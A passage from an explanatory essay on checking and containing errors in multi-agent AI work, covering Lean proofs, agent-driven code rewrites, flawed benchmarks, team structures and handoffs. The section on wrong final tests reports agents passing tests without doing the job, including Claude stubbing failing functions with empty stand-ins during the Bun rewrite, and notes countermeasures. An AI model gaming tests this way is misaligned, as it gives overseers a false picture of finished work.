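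Mathematics comes closest to the conditions of the file-transfer example. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the number of agents who worked on it and the number of their ideas that failed don't affect the result.

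OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that on October 18, 2026, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day.

After a Lean check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Suppose a theorem describes every solution of an equation, but a mistake in the Lean definition gives the equation no solutions. The theorem is then trivially true, and the kernel accepts a proof that establishes nothing about the original problem.

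Reading the statements is much less work than reading the proofs. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, it listed the 12 main statements and the axioms behind each one. Anyone checking the translation could read those 12 statements instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains.

People who rely on a result also need to be able to check it. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to prove that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not published the proof when it announced the result, so outsiders could not yet check it. By contrast, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had published Lean versions of their work on related problems.

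Without a formal version, checking is much slower. In February 2026, OpenAI shared its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems in specialised fields. After feedback from experts, OpenAI could say only that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Software rewrites can also have a strong final check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model that did the work.

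The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the rewrite at once, and it took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. For most changes, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. They made more than a million comparisons on each of the main operating systems. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six supported platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

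Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently:

- In Zig, a line inside an assertion (a built-in check that something is true) ran in every version of the program. In Rust, the compiler removed that line from the release version, so a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes broke. The debugging version still worked.
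- An agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.
- An update menu showed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

That is about one known regression for every 28,000 lines of the original. By the product rule, a rewrite of this size would almost always contain errors. This one succeeded because developers could repair the remaining errors, and Sumner says they have fixed all 19.

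The tests could miss many bugs. Developers had regularly run the same suite on the old version, yet the new version fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig release. After the merge, the team did 11 rounds of security review and set up a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun around the clock. This program has led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

### Replacing a system while people use it

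GitHub took a more gradual approach when it rewrote the Copilot runtime, the program that manages its coding agents' sessions, tools and model calls. The move to 800,000 lines of Rust took about three and a half months (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. Problems could therefore appear in use before the whole rewrite was finished.

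Colleagues reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Engineer's Codex warns that agents are most likely to miss behaviour in the old system that people rely on but nobody has written down or tested.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service that connects customers' software to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but customers often depend on quirks that the tests don't cover. The engineers therefore used the old service to check the new one, and teams of agents tracked down the differences.

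Comparing two systems directly can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used AI to translate about 25,000 lines of C++ to Rust, required the new program's output to match the original's byte for byte, and found no regressions. This is weak evidence that exact comparison works better than Bun's tests, since at Bun's rate we would expect only about one known regression in a program of that size.

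### When the final test is wrong

A final test can reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited some of these tests and found that many rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a particular error message that the task never specified.

If a final test rejected 20% of correct reports at random, the ten-stage pipeline with no other check would need about 22 stages of work per accepted report instead of 17.5. A test that rejects every correct answer is worse, because only wrong answers can pass it.

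Agents can also satisfy a test without doing the job, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's tests. During the Bun rewrite, the instruction to get the code to compile led Claude to replace functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

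Developers can make tests harder to game by preventing agents from editing them and by hiding some test cases from the agents. Developers should also confirm that the tests ran, as Sumner did before merging the new code.

Many tasks have no complete test. Engineer's Codex notes that a new product is harder to verify than a rewrite, because its designers may still be deciding what it should do. In the report pipeline, a program can check that each figure matches the filing and that the sums are right, but a person may have to judge whether the report explains the rise in costs correctly.

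### What a failed check leaves unknown

A rejected report, like a checksum mismatch, indicates that something went wrong but not where. In the ten-stage pipeline, each stage has a 5% chance of making a new error, and learning that the report is wrong raises that chance to only about 12%. With an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, about one in 12 rejected reports is actually correct.

A test with many parts gives more information about what went wrong than a single verdict on a whole report. When one of Bun's tests failed, the system saved the error message and a record of which functions were running, and an agent used these to propose a fix.

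Saving every stage's output makes the search much shorter. If a wrong output stays wrong through all later stages, the developer can check the output of stage five first to learn whether the error entered by that stage or after it. By halving the remaining stages each time, the developer needs at most four checks to find where the report first went wrong. The pipeline can then restart from the last correct output instead of from the beginning.

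## Which arrangement of agents contains errors best?

The arrangement of the agents determines how far an error can travel before anything checks it. The largest comparison so far, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues), tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the task sets), for a total of 260 configurations. The prompts, tools and average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt stayed the same, so a team's messages used tokens that a single agent could use for the task.

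The table gives average success rates for the two most extreme task sets and for all six together.

| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Sequential planning | All six task sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 46.6% |
| Parallel workers | about 55% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Orchestrator with workers | 63.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% |
| All-to-all discussion | 60.9% | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator with some discussion | 60.4% | 34.6% | 45.2% |

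An orchestrator with workers did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, while parallel workers did 70.0% worse than a single agent on planning. The differences were smaller on the other four task sets. The best team beat a single agent by 9.2% on web browsing and 5.6% on office tasks, but every team did 2% to 15% worse on software repairs.

No arrangement was best overall, because the task mattered more than how the agents were connected. Financial questions divide well because one agent can read the news while another searches company filings. The planning tasks came from Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In a team, the orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work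 was necessary. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so with the same token budget they had about a quarter as many tokens per turn.

### What does "17-fold error amplification" mean?

In this study's best-known figures, parallel workers amplify errors 17.2 times and an orchestrator only 4.4 times. Many readers take these as increases in the number of wrong answers. For example, Banu (2026) treats them in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* as a team's error rate divided by a single agent's, though he warns against using them directly in his own formulas.

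These figures can't be ratios of error rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high. The current version of the paper says they measure extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in execution traces. It says the teams' task error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The average success rates in the table imply lower ratios, from 0.98 for all-to-all discussion to 1.18 for parallel workers.

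The parallel workers also had no way to correct one another. The last step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the workers' poor results are not evidence against voting.

Banu calculates that if three workers on such a team each write a different part of a program, and each has a 10% chance of error, at least one part is wrong 27% of the time. A reviewer who catches half the errors lowers that to 14%. In general, if each worker is as error-prone as one agent doing the whole job, dividing the job among *n* workers multiplies the chance of failure by at most *n*. In practice each part is smaller than the whole, and presumably easier.

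The rate of factual errors is a better measure of containment. Kim and colleagues found that it fell by an average of 22.7% when agents could check one another's work, and by 31.4% on financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. It rose by 4.6% with parallel workers. An orchestrator was especially good at preventing omissions, where an agent fails to use something already established. Omissions affected 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, compared with 16% to 25% with single agents.

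### How well can a developer predict the best arrangement?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success. It explains 37% of the variance in success among configurations held back from the fit, compared with 51% in an earlier version of the paper, which used four task sets. A simpler model that uses only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so detailed measures of coordination add very little.

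The model ranked arrangements better than it predicted success rates. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice, but those cases came from task sets already used to fit it.

The paper's practical rule is that a team helps when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks and hurts above that. The rule predicted the right direction in 15 of 16 further comparisons, each with only 20 tasks. The 45% threshold is uncertain, though, because it comes from dividing a coefficient that is too uncertain to distinguish from zero by another coefficient.

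*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy, all running on the same model. Yang and Shi decided on their main tests in advance and limited the team to four times the tokens of a fairly long single-agent conversation.

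Thirteen combinations of model and company passed basic technical checks. The team did worse in 12 of them and about the same in one. It lost by 30.5 percentage points on average. Two of the combinations were clearly below the 45% threshold, where the rule predicts a gain, but the team lost by 13 points in one and 22 in the other.

About three-quarters of the average loss came from conversations that ran out of tokens. But when Yang and Shi removed the token limit for the three combinations where single agents had done worst, the team only matched the single agent in two and still scored 10 points lower in the third. The team also used 2.6 to 5.5 times as many tokens.

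This team also had a serious design fault: the orchestrator instructed the database agent without knowing which tools that agent had. The results are therefore strong evidence against this team, but weaker evidence about teams in general.

### Is one agent better at the same cost?

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer one agent, based on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If an analyst sees only another agent's notes on a filing, it cannot use them to recover information the notes left out. An agent with the filing itself has at least as much information to work with.

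In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts when both had the same number of thinking tokens. Yang and Shi, summarising what appears to be the same study, note that a single agent was best or tied for best at every token budget except the smallest.

The theoretical argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context. The experiments on long tasks showed that agents often don't, so a team can do better if shorter contexts save more information than the handoffs lose.

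The choice of models may matter more than the connections between them. *AgentBalance* (2025) chooses a model for each agent before deciding how to connect them. At its tightest token budget, it scored 71.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.8% for a rival way of designing teams. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in teams that searched the web, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This fits how errors pass down a chain, since an orchestrator that never reads the source may be unable to fix a wrong figure.

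### Does a hierarchy survive a faulty agent?

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when one agent in a team keeps making mistakes. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors or altered its messages directly, typically corrupting a fifth of the lines or sentences. They did not tell the other agents about the errors.

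They tested six existing systems, two for each type of structure, on programming, maths, translation and judging the quality of texts.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One way, from each agent to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent reads the others' work | 5.5% |

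The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and with both ways of adding errors. But the systems differed in more than their structure. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debated the same question before a judge decided, so the judge had a second answer to compare with the faulty one. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to several agents doing the same subtask.

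The protection therefore probably comes from redundancy as much as from hierarchy. An orchestrator that gives each worker a different filing gets only one answer per filing, so it has nothing to compare and could be nearly as vulnerable as a chain. The choice of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchies, because one linear and one flat system attempted only programming, where errors did by far the most damage (a drop of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation).

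A vulnerable structure can still recover if its agents can challenge or correct messages. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the messages it received and added an inspector to correct them. In the two most vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

### What does each extra tier cost?

A hierarchy can have more than two levels, with workers managing other workers. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) calculates what each level loses and protects.

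Suppose a task requires *N* separate findings, and an agent that receives *b* findings keeps each one with probability *C*/*b*^δ. Here *C* is the chance that a finding survives when it is the only one, and δ measures how quickly the chance of survival falls as *b* grows. In a tree with *k* tiers where every agent receives the same number of items, *b* is the *k*th root of *N*, and each finding has to survive *k* agents. The crowding factors, *b*^−δ at each agent, multiply to *N*^−δ for any number of tiers, because adding tiers gives each agent a smaller context, which reduces its losses, but makes each finding pass through more agents.

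The instructions can also go wrong on the way down. If an agent understands a brief correctly with probability μ, then

findings that reach the final answer = *C*ᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × *N*¹⁻ᵟ

He estimates *C* at 0.57, δ at 0.34 and μ at 0.94. Each extra tier therefore keeps only about 54% (0.57 × 0.94) of the findings that would otherwise have arrived.

In return, an extra tier protects the top agent. That agent's context lasts for the whole task, and a bad item is hard to remove from it, while a worker's context disappears when the worker finishes. If each item has a probability ε of being wrong and the top agent reads *b* items, the chance that all are right is (1 − ε)ᵇ. The table applies both formulas to 100 findings with a 2% error rate.

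| Tiers | Items the top agent reads | Findings in the final answer | Chance that every item it reads is right | Findings × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single agent) | 100 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

By this measure, two tiers are best. For 100 findings, the second tier is worth adding only if more than about 0.7% of items are wrong. The best number of tiers rises to only three for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

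### How much is really lost?

The estimate of *C* comes from records of single agents doing web research. In the 550 cases where a search returned exactly one result, the agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57% of the time. The estimate counts the other 43% as lost.

But an agent may ignore a search result because it is useless, and He acknowledges that such results make *C* look too low. An ignored result also stays in the agent's context, where the agent can use it later, unlike a fact that a worker leaves out of its report. Agents mentioned roughly a third of the results regardless of how many a search returned, from five to 41, as we would expect if about a third were relevant.

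We can be confident about the direction of the effect, since a summary can't contain more findings than its sources, but not about its size. If *C* were 0.9, a second tier would keep 85% of the findings instead of 54%. The estimate of μ is also uncertain, because it depends mostly on how failures increased with the number of handoffs in one system, Magentic-One.

The formula may overstate the protection too. It gives a worker's summary the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single source, even though the summary draws on ten sources. An error disappears with the worker's context only if the worker leaves it out of the report, so an extra tier contains errors only to the extent that its agents filter them. In the Boeing example, the wrong cost reached the analyst through the extracting agent's notes. If workers passed on wrong findings as readily as right ones, about 2% of the findings in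 the final answer would be wrong in either design.

The formula also treats a single wrong item as a complete failure, which He concedes is too harsh for most long tasks.

Cost is a separate reason to divide large jobs. An agent with a long context must reprocess it at every step, so its token use grows faster than the number of findings. For the same spending, He estimates that two tiers deliver more than a single agent does only above about 400 findings. That threshold depends on the doubtful value of *C*, and would be lower if summaries lost less than he assumes.

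### Fewer handoffs, with clear owners

Developers can reduce the number of handoffs in any arrangement. If 6% of briefs go wrong, as He estimates, all nine handoffs in the ten-stage pipeline would succeed 57% of the time. Grouping the ten stages under four agents would leave three handoffs, which would all succeed 83% of the time. The stages would still make their own errors, but an agent that both interprets the figures and drafts the text would not need a brief to pass on the interpretation.

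*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that teams of programming agents broke down where parts of the program connected and no agent was responsible for the connection. Adding a line to an agent's prompt telling it to coordinate did not make it a real coordinator.

The same study ran its tests twice. The results were close on a task with a fixed sequence, where average measurements typically differed by about 7% between runs, but varied much more where the team could organise itself. A developer who compares two loose arrangements by running each one once may therefore mistake chance variation for a real difference.

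Developers can also add or remove connections in response to a particular failure. *MANTA* (2026) changes a team's structure based on its trace. When three agents agreed too early, it added a link between a worker and the agent checking the work. When parallel agents repeated an action that changed something, such as writing the same record twice, it made them work in sequence.

### Original sources and structured messages

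Giving later agents the original source lets them recover details that a summary left out. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) proposes attaching each claim to its evidence, such as a passage or a database row. In the report pipeline, the $71.2 billion figure would arrive with a link to the line in the filing, so the analyst could check it in one step. The framework's effect has not been measured. In the handoff experiments, agents copied wrong drafts even when they had good evidence of their own, so the system also has to make agents check the evidence.

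A shared source also creates a risk of common-cause failure, because a mistake in it affects every agent that reads it. Access to a shared source works best when the agents can also consult a second document.

Structured messages address a different problem, which is that an agent may lack information about what the next one needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that delegates programming in free text. The programming agent starts a new conversation each time, so if the orchestrator doesn't mention the exact data field names, the program may use the wrong ones. The benchmark sorts these failures into three kinds: the orchestrator never had the name, the orchestrator had it but didn't pass it on, or the programming agent received it and still made a mistake. A developer could sort failures the same way for any handoff with required fields.

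The fault in Yang and Shi's team of agents gives the clearest measurement of how much a better interface can help. The orchestrator gave the database agent 2,744 orders to change a record, and the database agent carried out only 25% of them exactly as written. In 13% of the orders, the orchestrator named a tool that didn't exist. After the researchers showed the orchestrator the list of tools, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written, or 72%. That test was tiny, and the researchers didn't repeat the main experiment with the list, so the effect on customers' problems is unknown.

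*MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, goes further and replaces conversation between agents with files that contain the task, the data and the conditions for accepting the result. This prevents chat histories from piling up, but the description doesn't compare the files with ordinary messages. As with any format rule, a required field can still contain a wrong figure.

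### Separate contexts and limited permissions

A worker with its own context can try several things, make mistakes and return only the result. *CORPGEN* (2026), which simulates office work, uses this design so that a research agent's intermediate reasoning doesn't fill the main agent's context.

*RobotUse* (2026) measured the effect in a system that controls robots. The system completed 45.0% of 120 attempts when its workers had separate contexts, compared with 40.8% for a single agent with the same tools and instructions in one long conversation. The difference is only five attempts, so it could easily be due to chance. The savings were much clearer, as the single conversation used 4.9 times as many tokens and cost 2.4 times as much.

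Separation is less common between the tools of a single agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate policy for separating tools in the agents it studied, whose tools all left their results in one shared context. It suggests giving each tool call only the data it needs and labelling every piece of text with its origin. The labels would help an agent tell whether a figure came from a filing or from another agent's guess.

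Limited permissions restrict what an agent can do with a wrong belief. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) recommends them at every boundary between an agent and its users, its tools, other agents and the outside world. Its case for them rests more on argument than on measurement. In the report pipeline, an extracting agent that can only read filings cannot email a wrong report to a client, whatever errors it makes.

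An agent with permission to act can still act wrongly. In Yang and Shi's team of agents, only the database agent could change records. Wrong changes caused 43 failures in 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The team failed to make a necessary change in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agent.

### What have developers reported?

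Developers have given opposite advice about teams of agents. Anthropic's research product relies on parallel workers, although the company reported that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a 2025 post by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that agents working separately make conflicting assumptions and need to share their full context to avoid this.

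The companies disagree less than they appear to, because they were describing different work. Agents can search for separate facts without knowing what the others have found, but agents writing parts of the same program depend on each other's choices. Kim and colleagues' results roughly fit this distinction, with large gains on financial research and small losses on software repairs.

In practice, coding agents rarely delegate. In one study of 7,244 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, only 7.8% ever started a second agent. Those that did usually started just one, and none of the new agents started agents of their own. The agents also tended to delegate early in a session, and a fuller context made them slightly less likely to do so. They therefore don't delegate mainly because their context is overloaded, which is when a fresh one should help most.
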